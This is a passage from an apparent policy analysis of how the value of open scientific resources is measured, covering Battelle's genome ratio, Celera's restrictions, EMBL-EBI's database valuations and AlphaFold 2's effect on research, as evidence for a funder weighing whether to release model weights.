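*What is the Human Genome Worth?*, Drake's news article for *Nature*, collected reactions to the 2011 study. Bruce Weinberg, an economist at Ohio State University, called the study conventional and reasonably done for what it was, but objected to counting the pay of the people who sequenced the genome as a benefit: "Those aren't the benefits, those are the costs of sequencing the genome." Martin Grueber, one of the study's authors, replied that an input-output model was the best way to get a "big-picture sense" of the project's effects. Asked what taxpayers might have done with the money instead, he said, "We weren't getting engaged in that discussion." Grueber thus accurately conceded that the study did not compare the project with other uses of the money, and a return on investment means little without that comparison.

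According to Cossins, critics of the update complained that Battelle ignored other sources of investment and so credited too much to government. Battelle's own tables support this criticism. It estimated that in 2010 drug companies spent $9.1 billion on genomics research, while federal agencies spent $1.2 billion. Levitan adds that Battelle left out other countries' contributions to the project. Battelle did describe the growth of genomics as "a true public-private partnership", but it counted only public money as investment when calculating the return. In Battelle's defense, many of the companies may well have invested because the public project had shown them where to look. Measuring that effect would require knowing how much they would have invested without the project, which neither report estimates.

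The third complaint is that Battelle left out the project's intended benefit. Cossins reports the view that the project should be judged by its effect on human health. Battelle agreed in part, writing in 2011 that economic impact "may not necessarily be the best measure" of a public programme. Most of the 2011 report describes uses of genomics in medicine, farming and elsewhere, including tests for rare inherited diseases and drugs matched to a tumour's genes, but puts no value on them. The total includes the price of a genetic test, but not the benefit to a child who avoids years of wrong treatment because of it.

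This omission lowers the estimate, whereas the other two raise it, so the true social return could be above or below 141 to 1, and Battelle's calculation can't show which. Greg Lucier, chief executive of Life Technologies, called the method "actually pretty conservative", which is a reasonable description of how it treats health. Julia Lane, an economist at the American Institutes for Research, called the numbers in the update "ridiculous". Barry Bozeman, who studies science policy at the University of Georgia, expected the 2011 report to be useful to people who already wanted more money for such programmes.

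The ratio has a more basic defect for a funder deciding whether to post model weights. It covers the whole research programme, including the machines and methods developed with its funding, and the economic model behind it doesn't account for the terms on which anyone could use the results. If the project had sold its sequence to drug companies, their fees would have counted as output, but a free download counts as nothing until somebody uses it to make something for sale. The equivalent calculation for a protein model would divide the sales of companies that use such models by the cost of training one, and the result would be large whether or not the developer had released the weights.

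### The rule of rapid release

The project had a definite policy on access, separate from its spending. In February 1996 the main sequencing centres and their funders met in Bermuda. According to yourgenome's *How did the Human Genome Project make science more accessible?*, they agreed to put all human sequence from the project in the public domain within 24 hours of completion, and each centre agreed to tell the Human Genome Organisation (HUGO) what it planned to sequence. HUGO's *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting* (1996) lists the endorsers, who included officers of the NIH's genome centre, the US Department of Energy, Britain's Wellcome Trust and Medical Research Council, and the German and Japanese genome programmes. They noted that legal constraints might make compliance hard for some centres. The policy was reaffirmed at a second meeting in 1997.

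Until then, American centres had been allowed six months. Funders could enforce the new rule by holding a breach against a centre when it next applied for a grant. The rule's stated purpose was to encourage research and maximise the data's benefit to society. It also helped the centres coordinate their work and check its quality, and some scholars think it was meant to discourage people from patenting genes.

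The rule covered every gene that the public project sequenced, so the closed genes needed for comparison had to come from a competitor.

### Genes that Celera sequenced first

Celera, a company led by the scientist Craig Venter, set out in 1998 to sequence the human genome within three years. The public project brought its completion date forward from 2005 to 2003. Both published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing while the public project continued, so the sequences of some genes were available only from Celera for up to two years. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010), the economist Heidi Williams used these genes to estimate how Celera's restrictions affected later research.

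Anyone could view Celera's data on its website or order it on a free DVD. They could use it for non-commercial research and publish the results if they agreed not to pass the data on. Commercial use required a negotiated licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory, even though they knew the same sequences would be free by 2003. Venter explained that they "didn't want to wait for it."

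Of the 27,882 genes in Williams's data, 1,682 were available only from Celera for a time. For each gene, Williams counted the scientific papers about its links to human traits and diseases, recorded whether researchers had found such a link, and checked whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on it by 2009. The simplest comparison is between the Celera genes and the 2,851 other genes whose sequences also appeared in 2001.

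| Outcome | Celera genes | Other genes from 2001 | Gap after allowing for earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.24 | 2.12 | 0.33 |
| Any reported link to a trait or disease | 40.1% | 56.3% | 15.8 points |
| Well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 1.7 points |
| Diagnostic test available in 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% | 1.4 points |

Access does not explain all of the raw difference. Part of the public project targeted genes that doctors already cared about, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, which left Celera with a less promising set. Biologists had published less about the Celera genes between 1970 and 2000. The last column adjusts for those earlier papers, which shrinks the gap in new papers by more than half but hardly changes the gap in reported links. The four adjusted gaps are about 15%, 35%, 21% and 23% of the average for all genes. Williams summarizes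 the effect as a reduction of 20 to 30%.

Williams then used a difference-in-differences design to compare each gene with itself before and after it entered the public domain. While only Celera held a gene, researchers published 0.11 fewer papers a year on it, compared with an average of 0.24, and the chance that it had a reported link was 8.3 percentage points lower. The number of papers rose in the first year after the gene became free and stayed higher. Williams found no clear sign of a burst followed by a fall, which would be expected if scientists had merely been holding back finished papers until the restrictions ended.

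The most convincing comparison is between two groups of Celera's genes. The public project resequenced 1,047 of these genes by 2002 and the other 635 by 2003, and earlier publications on a gene did not predict when it was resequenced. The two groups started at similar levels. The number of papers published each year on the later group soon caught up, but the share of its genes with a reported link remained lower through the end of the data. Williams could not reject the possibility that the later group was permanently one year behind. A year of restricted access, under terms that let academics use the data for free, seems to have delayed knowledge about these genes by about a year.

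Using the raw gaps, Williams calculates that if the Celera genes had matched the others from 2001, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more genes with diagnostic tests. The same arithmetic with the adjusted gaps gives about 550 more papers and 24 more genes.

These totals also assume that the missing work did not happen elsewhere. A biologist put off by Celera's contract may have studied a gene whose sequence was free instead. Williams acknowledges this and cites surveys in which academic biologists changed projects when they could not get research inputs such as data and software. If all the work had moved to other genes, science would have lost no papers, and any loss would have come from biologists working on their second choice.

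Williams compares terms of access for sequences that already exist, so the estimate also does not show that the world would have been better off without Celera. Many observers credit the company with speeding up the public project, and investors might not have backed it without the prospect of selling access.

Williams suggests several reasons why deals between Celera and test developers failed, although in theory both would profit from a deal whenever a test was worth making, so the restrictions should have done no harm. A developer had to reveal its idea to a company that made genetic tests itself and might copy it. Celera could not know how much a test would cost to develop, so it could not know what fee the developer could afford. Academics needed no licence, but they too were unsure what the terms allowed. One scientist told Williams that she did not know whether the ban on redistribution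 stopped her from sharing the data with her own graduate students.

### Why gene patents had no comparable effect

Williams later studied gene patents with Bhaven Sampat and, in contrast to the earlier result, found that on average they had no quantitatively important effect on follow-on innovation (Sampat and Williams 2019, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*). They linked the gene sequences claimed in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. Patented genes had looked more valuable than others even before they were patented, so a simple comparison of the two would be misleading, this time by making patents appear to encourage research. To address this, Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful applications with genes in failed ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve applications more readily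 than others, which makes the outcome partly a matter of luck.

Both findings can be true because patents and Celera's terms restricted different things. Patent applicants have to disclose their inventions, and a biologist can download a patented sequence from a public database and compare it with others without signing anything. The patent matters if the biologist, or more likely a company, does something the owner could sue over. Celera controlled access to the data itself. Researchers had to accept its terms before they could see its sequences, and they could not share them with colleagues.

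Celera was also applying for patents on many of its genes. Most of the applications failed, but researchers could not have known in 2001 that they would, and some may have avoided the genes in case they were patented. If so, part of the effect that Williams measured came from uncertainty about future rights and not from the contract. Sampat and Williams's average may also hide exceptions. A patent on a gene used in a common and profitable test could block a lot of work even if thousands of other patents blocked none.

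### What the Celera result could predict about weights

Unlike Battelle's ratio, Williams's estimate is relevant to the kind of question a funder has about weights, because the sequence existed either way and only the terms changed. The closest modern parallel is a developer that offers weights for download under a licence that forbids redistribution and requires a separate agreement for commercial use. Williams's results give a reason to expect less follow-on work under such a licence than under free release, even from academics whose intended work the licence fully permits.

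The size of the effect for model weights is harder to predict from the genome evidence. The loss from a restrictive licence may be smaller for a protein model, because biologists who dislike the licence may find a rival model that is nearly as good, whereas those who wanted a particular gene could not substitute another. But a year's delay could take up a third of the useful life of a model that is superseded after three years, while it takes up little of the useful life of a gene sequence.

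A hosted model is further from anything that Williams studied. It is more restrictive than Celera in one respect, because Celera's academic users received the whole dataset to analyse as they liked, while users of a website don't receive the weights. Williams's estimate of 20 to 30 percent could therefore be too low for a group that wants to retrain the model, though it is probably too high for a biologist who wants one predicted structure.

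Sampat and Williams's result applies to a different case, in which a developer patents a model's method but still posts the weights for anyone to download. The evidence on genes suggests that such a patent would deter little research. Licences for weights fall somewhere between gene patents and Celera's terms. Users have to accept the licence before they download, as Celera's users did, but once they have the file they may disregard it as much as biologists seem to have disregarded most gene patents.

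## EMBL-EBI: what users say its databases are worth

Unlike Battelle, the consultants who valued EMBL-EBI started by asking users how much time its free databases save them and what they would pay to keep using them. In the latest valuation, Frontier Economics estimates the yearly benefit of about 30 databases at 16, 53 or 108 times their yearly cost, depending on the measure.

The survey answers show convincingly that the databases are worth what they cost, but the ratio of value to cost is much less certain. The surveys contain very little that would help a funder value a model's weights.

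### Who commissioned the studies and who answered

Three studies in ten years have estimated the value of EMBL-EBI's databases. Neil Beagrie, a British consultant, and John Houghton of Victoria University in Melbourne wrote the first two, *The Value and Impact of the European Bioinformatics Institute* (2016) and *Data-driven discovery* (2021). EMBL-EBI commissioned the 2016 and 2026 studies and led the evaluation programme that included the 2021 study. It also supplied the web logs and cost figures. *Value for money*, a set of slides by Barlow, the institute's head of strategic project management, lists "attracting more investment" among the reasons for measuring impact.

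The institute has an interest in high figures, though it hasn't always chosen the highest one available. The 2016 study valued the time users saved at £1 billion to £5 billion a year, and EMBL's announcement of the results, *What is the value of open data?*, led with the £1 billion.

For the 2026 study, 2,563 people answered a survey in June and July 2025. Seven in ten worked in universities or scientific institutes, 14% in companies and 6% in hospitals. Many skipped the hard questions. Only 798 said what they would pay, and only 803 said how much time they save. The consultants removed extreme or unusable answers, which left 761 on payment and 749 on time, so each remaining respondent represents almost 700 users.

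The 2021 survey drew 5,662 responses, but only after a campaign of emails, newsletters, notices on the pages of 17 databases and a video from the institute's directors. Beagrie and Houghton warned at the time that response rates to such surveys were falling so fast that the method might stop being viable.

### From 41 million addresses to 520,000 users

EMBL-EBI's logs record internet addresses, not people, and 41 million different addresses reached its site in 2024. One biologist can account for dozens of them by working at home, in the office and on a phone, and because internet providers keep reassigning addresses. Fomitchev (2010), in *How google analytics and conventional cookie tracking techniques overestimate unique visitors*, estimated that a year's count of addresses overstates the number of visitors about 80 times. Frontier's consultants divided by 80. They added 5% for people who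 fetch data by routes that the web logs miss and 5% for people who share an address, then took off 9% because more people now work partly from home:

41,000,000 / 80 × (1 + 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.09) ≈ 518,000,

or about 520,000 after rounding.

Every total in the study is proportional to this number, and so depends on the divisor of 80. Frontier Economics cites later work by Mishra and colleagues (2020) that implies a divisor of about 40, which would double the number of users and all the benefits. It therefore calls its own estimate conservative.

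The estimates of growth are weaker still. The consultants report that the number of users has risen 163% since the 2016 study, and say that both earlier studies also started from 80. According to Barlow, however, the 2016 study divided by 7. It then multiplied by 1.16 for shared addresses and divided by 9, because the average respondent used nine of the institute's services:

10,800,000 / 7 × 1.16 / 9 ≈ 199,000.

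Beagrie and Houghton later said that logs overcount users by a factor of about 7 over a month and 80 over a year. With 80 in place of 7, the 2016 study's estimate would have been about 17,000 users. The rise in estimated users since 2021, from 450,000–500,000 to 520,000, is no more reliable. The logs also showed about 41 million addresses in 2020, and the estimate rose mainly because the consultants deducted less for home working.

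Beagrie and Houghton put the number of life scientists in the world at 2 to 2.5 million, so half a million users is plausible. Dividing 41 million by 7 would give an implausible total of almost 6 million. This comparison doesn't show whether 40 or 80 is more accurate.

### The four measures

The consultants compare each benefit with a yearly cost of £110 million, which is what EMBL-EBI spends on its data services plus an allowance for partner organisations' contributions. They leave out the cost of producing the data in laboratories, reasoning that researchers would have done those experiments anyway.

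| Measure | Average per user | Yearly total | Total divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | £3,352 a year | £1.7bn | 16 |
| Time saved | 11 hours a week | £11.8bn | 108 |
| Time spent using the data | 5.4 hours a week | £5.8bn | 53 |
| Returns on research enabled | calculated from the two kinds of time | £6.3bn | 57 |

The survey measured willingness to pay by asking people the most they would pay each year to keep their access if it were no longer free. The average answer, £3,352, multiplied by 520,000 users gives £1.7 billion. But the median was £89, and the half of respondents who named that sum or less contribute under 2% of the total. If every user paid the median, the total would be £46 million, less than half of what the databases cost.

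Beagrie and Houghton argue for the mean because it is the only average that includes everybody's stated preference. They are right, since a total has to include the few people who value the data very highly. But a small number of large answers, and the rule for discarding the very largest, then determine the result. Since 2021 the mean has hardly changed after inflation, while the median has fallen from £241 to £89. The total rose from £1.5 billion to £1.7 billion, almost entirely because the estimated number of users is higher. The ratio rose from 11 to 16, and more than half of that increase comes from a fall in the real cost of running the databases.

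These answers also allow a rough estimate of how much of the benefit depends on free access. To cover £110 million from 520,000 people, EMBL-EBI would have to charge each of them about £212 a year. More than half say they would not pay that, so a subscription would shut most users out unless their employers paid. But everyone who left would have been willing to pay less than £212, so by this measure at most £110 million, or about 6% of the £1.7 billion, depends on free access. The 6% is probably too low, because people without a budget say they would pay only small sums, and because a subscription would probably also restrict sharing, as Celera's terms did.

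**Time saved.** Respondents said that access saves them 2.2 hours a day on average, or 11 hours a week. The consultants value an hour at £46, which is the 2021 study's estimate of average pay and employment costs, raised for inflation. Their total implies a working year of about 45 weeks:

520,000 × 11 hours × 45 weeks × £46 ≈ £11.8 billion.

Eleven hours is more than a third of the 31 hours a week that respondents spend on research, and twice the time they spend with EMBL-EBI's data. The figure could still be reasonable, since the median respondent finds the data in five minutes and thinks finding an equivalent elsewhere would take eight hours.

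Frontier Economics reports that the value of time saved has risen 44% from the midpoint of the 2021 estimate, which ranged from £2.6 billion to £11 billion. The 2021 study gave a range because its survey asked for a percentage improvement without making clear whether it meant all research time or only time spent with EMBL-EBI's data. Compared with the top of that range, adjusted for inflation, the value has fallen.

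The value of the time users spend on the data is a minimum estimate of what the data is worth to them, because they wouldn't spend 5.4 hours a week on something worth less than that time. This reasoning is sound, but the estimate doesn't measure net benefit. Someone whose hour is worth £46 and who gets exactly £46 of value from it has gained nothing overall, and the ratio of 53 is a cost to users divided by a cost to EMBL-EBI. The estimate can also fall when the service improves, since a faster website would reduce the time users spend.

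This is a practical problem because the time people spend using the data has fallen, from about 7.1 hours a week in 2021 to 5.4, and its value has fallen from £6.7 billion to £5.8 billion. The consultants suggest that people may now work more efficiently, get the data through other organisations' tools, have returned to lab work after the pandemic, or find the data less valuable. They could not tell which from the survey. A change in the question's wording may also account for some of the fall. A narrower version of the measure counts only the time it takes to find the data, at five minutes for each of 199 accesses a year, and comes to about £400 million, or four times the cost.

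**Returns on research enabled.** The last measure tries to capture what the rest of society gains. It starts with the time that users save, on the assumption that they put it into more research. To this it adds the part of their time with the data that they could not have spent without EMBL-EBI, which the consultants put at 67%. They then assume that research has a social rate of return of 40%, so that £100 spent on it brings society, including whoever paid, £40 a year. The inputs in the technical annex reproduce the published total:

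(0.67 × £5.8 billion + £11.8 billion) × 0.40 ≈ £6.3 billion.

Beagrie and Houghton took the 40% from the economic literature, not from the survey, choosing it as the middle of a range of 20% to 60%. Frontier Economics kept it after reviewing more recent work, including two reviews of its own. In one, it recommended around 40% as a cautious average. In the other, it put the average return on public research at "up to 40%", which makes 40% look less cautious for databases whose users are mostly academics. The total would be £3.1 billion at 20% and £9.4 billion at 60%.

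The 67% overstates the share of use that could not have happened otherwise, because it includes people who said they could find or rebuild the data with "significant additional time and effort". Their research would still have gone ahead, but more slowly, and the extra time is already counted in the 11 hours. Only 29% said that finding an equivalent would be impossible. Using 29% in the formula reduces the total to £5.4 billion.

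The bigger change came from adding time saved, which the earlier studies left out of this measure and which now makes up three quarters of it. Beagrie and Houghton's method for research that depended on the databases would put the 2026 figure at about £1.6 billion, the same as in 2021 after inflation. They also warned that such returns "cannot be directly attributed" to the databases, which are one of several contributors to the research. The new study also projects the £6.3 billion forward and gets a present value of £14 billion to £44 billion. The low figure assumes that knowledge loses 15% of its value each year and lasts 20 years, and the high figure assumes a 5% annual loss over 30 years.

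### Why nobody should add them up

The consultants don't add the four totals, which would come to £25.6 billion, or more than 230 times the cost. Adding them would count the same hours more than once. The £6.3 billion is a return on the hours already valued at £11.8 billion and on part of the hours valued at £5.8 billion. Willingness to pay overlaps with both, because someone deciding what access is worth will naturally think of the time it saves.

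The four estimates are best read as measures of roughly the same thing, and they disagree widely. The median respondent reports saving two hours a day, worth over £20,000 a year at £46 an hour, but would pay only £89. Tight budgets must explain some of the difference. Respondents may also be more generous when estimating hours saved than when saying how much they would pay.

### How well the figures hold up

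People who finish a long survey about EMBL-EBI probably use its databases more than most. The median respondent reported 199 accesses a year, nearly one every working day. The figure of 520,000 comes from every address that reached the site, including those of people who looked up one gene and never returned, and perhaps some automated visitors. The calculation applies a saving of 11 hours a week to all of them. Frontier Economics could not weight the answers to correct for this. It notes, as reassurance, that the five leading countries account for between 56% and 59% of both the respondents and the addresses in the logs. Respondents therefore live in much the same places as other users, but they could still use the databases much more.

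To deal with guesses more directly, the consultants used a large language model, with human review, to sort the explanations that people wrote for their answers. On willingness to pay, 17% of those who explained themselves had guessed or had no clear basis, and removing them raised the average from £3,352 to £3,484. On time saved, 11% had guessed and 27% said they couldn't or wouldn't estimate. Removing both groups lowered the average from 2.2 hours a day to 2.1. Neither result changed much. The check doesn't filter out people who gave no explanation, or who were confident and wrong.

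Only 9% of the people who explained the amount they would pay based it on what the data was worth to their work. More than a third based it on what they or their institution could afford, and 21% compared EMBL-EBI with other subscriptions, such as Netflix or ChatGPT. Limited budgets make the total understate the databases' value, but people also tend to overstate what they would pay when the money is imaginary. The survey also asked how much people would need to be paid to give up access for a year, which removes the budget limit. The mean answer was £1 million and the median £436. Multiplying that mean by 520,000 users would give £520 billion, a figure the consultants sensibly left out.

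Respondents also had to imagine working without the databases, which many of them have never done. Beagrie and Houghton expected this problem to get worse as open data became normal and scientists forgot the alternatives. Organisations that have built their systems around the data may give better answers. Staff at Genomics England, which sequences patients' genomes for the National Health Service, told Frontier Economics that replacing EMBL-EBI's genome database could take two or three years. In the long run, they expected to diagnose as many patients with rare diseases as before by using the American equivalents. If that is typical, some of the saving that the study counts every year is a one-off cost of switching. But staff at Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen, expected fewer diagnoses if half of the available data and annotation disappeared.

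None of this seriously weakens the conclusion that the databases are worth having. £110 million spread over 520,000 users is £212 each, or 4.6 hours of their time at £46 an hour. The databases therefore cover their cost if the average user saves about six minutes a week, and respondents reported saving 11 hours a week. Even if they exaggerated fifty-fold, the benefits would exceed the costs. But because the case for funding the databases would hold despite such large errors, it gives little reason to rely on the figure of 108.

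### One benefit, credited twice

The totals cover only people who use EMBL-EBI directly. The consultants had no reliable way to count secondary use, so they left it out and regard the totals as a lower bound. Some of the largest secondary benefits now come through AI models, and it isn't obvious how much of those benefits to credit to the databases.

When asked whether EMBL-EBI's resources had helped them train or evaluate machine-learning or other AI models, 42% of the 1,072 people who answered said they had, including 9% who called the contribution small. Another 51% said the question did not apply to them, which leaves very few who do such work and got no help from them.

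ModelAngelo, a machine-learning tool from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, automates much of the work of placing a protein's atoms in a three-dimensional map of its density. Software makes the map from electron microscope images of the frozen protein, and placing the atoms by hand takes a long time. ModelAngelo's developers trained it on density maps from one public archive, EMDB, paired with the finished atomic structures and protein sequences from another, the Protein Data Bank. One of them told Frontier Economics, "Without [EMBL-]EBI, there would be no ModelAngelo", and could name no other data that would have worked.

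Suppose ModelAngelo saves biologists 10,000 hours in a year. An economist valuing the archives, including their secondary use, would credit them with all 10,000 hours, because the tool would not exist without the data. An economist valuing ModelAngelo would also count all 10,000, because without the tool the biologists would be placing atoms by hand. Each estimate is right for its own purpose, since the first measures what society would lose if it had never had the archives, and the second what it would lose without the model. But adding them together would count the same 10,000 hours twice.

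There is no fair way to divide the 10,000 hours between the archives and the model, because both were necessary. What a funder should count therefore depends on its decision. A funder choosing how to release a model can take the archives as given and count only what each form of release would add. A funder setting budgets for both should count the hours once.

The argument from open data to open weights is circular if it counts the benefits of AI models in the return on an archive, then uses that return to predict the benefits of AI models. The headline figures already include some of these benefits. The AlphaFold Database is one of EMBL-EBI's resources, and 8% of respondents named it as the one they used most, behind only UniProt and Ensembl. What respondents would pay for "data", and the time it saves them, therefore includes the value of a model's predictions. The study has a separate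 case study of the database's influence on research, but the four totals still include the database.

Open data can also produce returns through tools that are not open. CryoSPARC, made by the Canadian company Structura Biotechnology, reconstructs density maps from microscope images. Academics use it for free, and companies pay. One of its developers said that building it would have been much slower without EMBL-EBI's public collection of raw images. Any benefits from CryoSPARC therefore count in favour of open data, but they are not evidence about whether Structura should have given the program away.

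### The same sums for an open model

Suppose the funder's laboratory has posted the weights of its protein model and also runs the model on a website. To value the release the way EMBL-EBI's databases were valued, a consultant would need the following.

| Input | For the databases | For the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Web addresses divided by 80 | Number of people running copies on their own machines |
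| Willingness to pay | Most they would pay to keep access | Most they would pay for the weights, given the free website |
| Time saved | Compared with having no access to EMBL-EBI | Compared with using the website, less time spent on installation |
| Time in use | Hours spent working with the data | Hours of staff time, not of computing |
| Research otherwise impossible | 67% by the survey's generous definition | Share that needs the weights and not just predictions |
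| Yearly cost | £110 million | Posting the file, plus what users spend on running it |

Nobody has figures for the right-hand column except the cost of posting the file. The number of users is unknown because a downloaded model can run for years without sending any data back to its developer, and download counts are a poor substitute. Even commercial software has this problem. CryoSPARC's makers reported about 6,500 active installations at academic institutions and laboratories in 2025, but not how many people use each one, and Frontier Economics could not get a comparable figure for companies. Model users would also be harder to survey than EMBL-EBI's, because they have no reason to come back after downloading the file, whereas EMBL-EBI can put a notice on a page that biologists visit every week.

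The comparison with the website matters most. Imagine that 2,000 people run the downloaded model, and that each says it saves three hours a week compared with having no model at all. The method used for the databases gives

2,000 × 3 hours × 45 weeks × £46 ≈ £12.4 million a year.

If the website would have saved them two and a half of those hours, the weights account for the other half-hour, or £2.1 million. If their work requires something the website can't do, such as retraining the model on confidential data, the weights may account for nearly all of the £12.4 million. The standard survey question would produce the same answer in both cases.

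Time in use would be an even more misleading measure of value for a model than for a database. Users spend no time on a model while it runs overnight but can spend hours installing one with bad instructions, so the measure would favour the worse product. Asking users what they would pay is at least coherent, but those who have already bought hardware to run the model would give an amount on top of what they spent on it.

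To estimate the returns on research done with a model, the consultant would also have to guess how many years people will use the model before they move to a better one. EMBL-EBI, by contrast, can expect new research from its databases every year for as long as it maintains them. The assumption that knowledge lasts 20 or 30 years may be as reasonable for a model as for a database, because research done with a model can stay useful long after the model is obsolete.

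Finally, the ratio stops being informative. If the laboratory spends £20,000 a year on keeping the file available, and the consultant leaves out the cost of training the model just as the EMBL-EBI studies leave out the cost of producing data, then £12.4 million of benefit gives a ratio of about 620. That is far higher than any of the EMBL-EBI ratios, mainly because the users pay for the computing. If hardware and installation cost them £4 million a year, including that cost lowers the ratio to about 3. Beagrie and Houghton advise anyone choosing between alternatives to look at net benefits as well as the ratio, and for weights the net benefit is the better guide. Here it is £8.4 million before any comparison with the website, and may be negative after it.

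## What AlphaFold changed in research

Several groups of researchers have compared what biologists did before and after July 2021, when Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code and, with EMBL-EBI, opened a free database that began with 365,000 predicted protein structures. Their studies measure outcomes such as how many structures biologists determined by experiment, which proteins they studied and whether drug researchers followed. An economist would need this information to estimate the release's monetary value, which the studies don't do.

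The main results could all be right even though they seem to conflict, because each comes from a different comparison. The total number of measured structures hardly changed, but the number rose by 41% for proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts well. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49% more structures than comparable colleagues.

### What AlphaFold 2 predicts

AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms mostly from evolutionary information. It searches genetic databases for related sequences and looks for pairs of amino acids that tend to change together, which suggests that the two are close to each other in the folded protein. Google DeepMind trained the network on about 170,000 measured structures and some of the network's own confident predictions for proteins whose structures nobody had measured (Mohnen and Gans, *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*,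 2026).

AlphaFold 2's accuracy surprised structural biologists. Every two years they hold a contest in which programs predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. Until 2016, the winners' average score rarely passed 40 out of 100. AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, and the judges had long treated 90 as equivalent to an experimental result, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026).

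AlphaFold gives every amino acid in a predicted structure a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how accurate the structure is around that point. Above 90, users can normally rely on the protein's backbone and on the side chains that stick out from it. Between 70 and 90, they can rely on the backbone. Scores below 50 often mark a stretch that has no fixed shape. Because one protein can contain both high-scoring and low-scoring stretches, Mohnen and Gans describe each protein by its coverage, the share of its amino acids that score 70 or more. Average coverage is 87%.

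Predictions with high confidence scores can still be wrong. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental results, in which roughly 10% of the most confidently placed amino acids were clearly out of position. AlphaFold 2 also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but many proteins change shape as they work or when a drug binds to them. Berkeley Lab, whose scientists took part in the comparison, calls the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses" and says experiments are still necessary to confirm the details. Scientific American warns that "largely solved" refers to a specific benchmark, not to all of structural biology.

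### The number of experiments hardly changed

Hill and Stein found that after 2021 researchers deposited measured structures in the Protein Data Bank at the same quarterly rate as before, or a slightly higher one. The rate should have fallen if predictions had replaced experiments. The count covers 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and March 2024, leaving out near-identical batches and coronavirus proteins. The number of papers reporting new structures also held steady, including in *Cell*, *Nature* and *Science*.

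More than 60% of the structures from the end of the period came from data collected after the release, so researchers weren't just finishing old projects. They shifted only slightly towards proteins that AlphaFold 2 predicts badly. The average confidence score of the proteins they measured fell by one point, while scores typically vary by more than ten.

Hill and Stein offer two explanations for why researchers still determine protein structures by experiment. Experiments may provide information that predictions don't, because an experimenter can capture a protein while it is bound to a drug molecule or under particular chemical conditions. Or specialists may keep doing the work they know, at around $100,000 per structure, after it has stopped being worth the cost. The count of experimental structures has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without AlphaFold 2.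 The software may have ended some projects and made a similar number of others possible.

Because the total has held steady, the value of the release can't be calculated as money saved on experiments. Measuring all 200 million structures now in the database would cost $20 trillion at $100,000 each, but nobody was going to measure them, and biologists have not cut back on the experiments they do run.

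### How predictions help to solve new structures

About three-quarters of the structures in the count came from X-ray crystallography. Researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and record the pattern of scattered rays. To compute the structure, they need the strength of each scattered wave and its phase (its position in its cycle), but the pattern records only the strength. They usually estimate the missing phases by *molecular replacement*, using the known structure of a similar protein as a first guess, and then correct that guess until it fits their data.

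As a rule of thumb, the two proteins must share at least 30% of their sequence, so before 2021 someone had to have already measured the structure of a fairly close relative. A good prediction can now serve as the first guess.

Hill and Stein found that the use of molecular replacement grew most for proteins with no detectable relative in the archive. Its share of X-ray structures for these proteins rose by 21 percentage points, from just under 50%. The share rose by 5 to 7 points for proteins with close relatives, where researchers already used the method more than 90% of the time. The gap between proteins with and without a usable relative fell from about 40 points to under 10 by early 2024.

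Researchers usually record which structure they started from, so this result doesn't depend on timing alone. By the end of the period, more than half of researchers working on a protein without a usable relative started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of the others. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that AlphaFold 2 itself changed how biologists work. It doesn't show how much time they saved or how many of these structures they would have solved anyway by slower methods.

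### Basic research on proteins without a structure

Most biologists never measure a protein's structure, but many would like to see one. To find out whether AlphaFold 2 helped them, Hill and Stein used proteins whose structures had already been measured as a comparison group, because a prediction adds little to what biologists know about those proteins. For a protein with no measured structure, the prediction may be the first view anyone has had.

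One example concerns fertilisation in zebrafish. The biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found a protein on the egg, called Bouncer, that was essential for fertilisation, but did not know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose structure nobody had solved and which nobody had connected with reproduction. Pauli's team suspected that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins formed a complex that recognises Bouncer, and confirmed this with further experiments.

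To look for a general pattern, Hill and Stein used SwissProt, a collection in which trained biologists link each protein to the important papers about it. Of the 546,646 proteins in their sample, 8% had a measured structure before the release. They counted papers from 2017 to 2024, leaving out those that reported structures. Because solved proteins started with about nine times as many papers each, they compared proportional changes:

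relative effect = (unsolved after / unsolved before) / (solved after / solved before).

In the simplest count, the estimates imply that papers fell by 29% for unsolved proteins and by 39% for solved ones, so papers on unsolved proteins rose by about 16% relative to papers on solved ones (0.71 / 0.61 ≈ 1.16). Both counts probably fell because SwissProt's curators take time to catch up with new papers. The comparison assumes that this backlog is equally bad for both groups.

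Dividing each paper among all the proteins it covers gives a rise of 22%, and counting only papers about a single protein gives 25%. The effect grew to between 35 and 40% by 2024. Papers on how proteins contribute to disease were among those that shifted late but strongly. The estimates fall to between 7 and 17% if a protein also counts as solved when someone has measured the structure of a relative that shares 30% of its sequence.

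None of these percentages shows that biologists wrote more papers. Before the release, unsolved proteins accounted for about 44% of the papers in the sample. If 5% of all papers had moved from solved to unsolved proteins and the total had stayed the same, the measured rise would still be 22%. If no papers had moved and all the extra ones were new, AlphaFold 2 would have added between 4,500 and 5,000 papers a year. The true increase could be anywhere between zero and that number, and biologists may also have gained from working on a protein they found more interesting.

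Citations support the link with AlphaFold 2 but don't account for the size of the shift. In 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved proteins did. But only about 2% of all the papers cited them, a small share compared with a shift of 35 to 40%. Either many biologists use the predictions without citing them, as Hill and Stein think, or something else also drew attention to unsolved proteins. Uncited use is plausible when people look up predictions in a browser, but it is hard to check.

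### More experiments on familiar proteins

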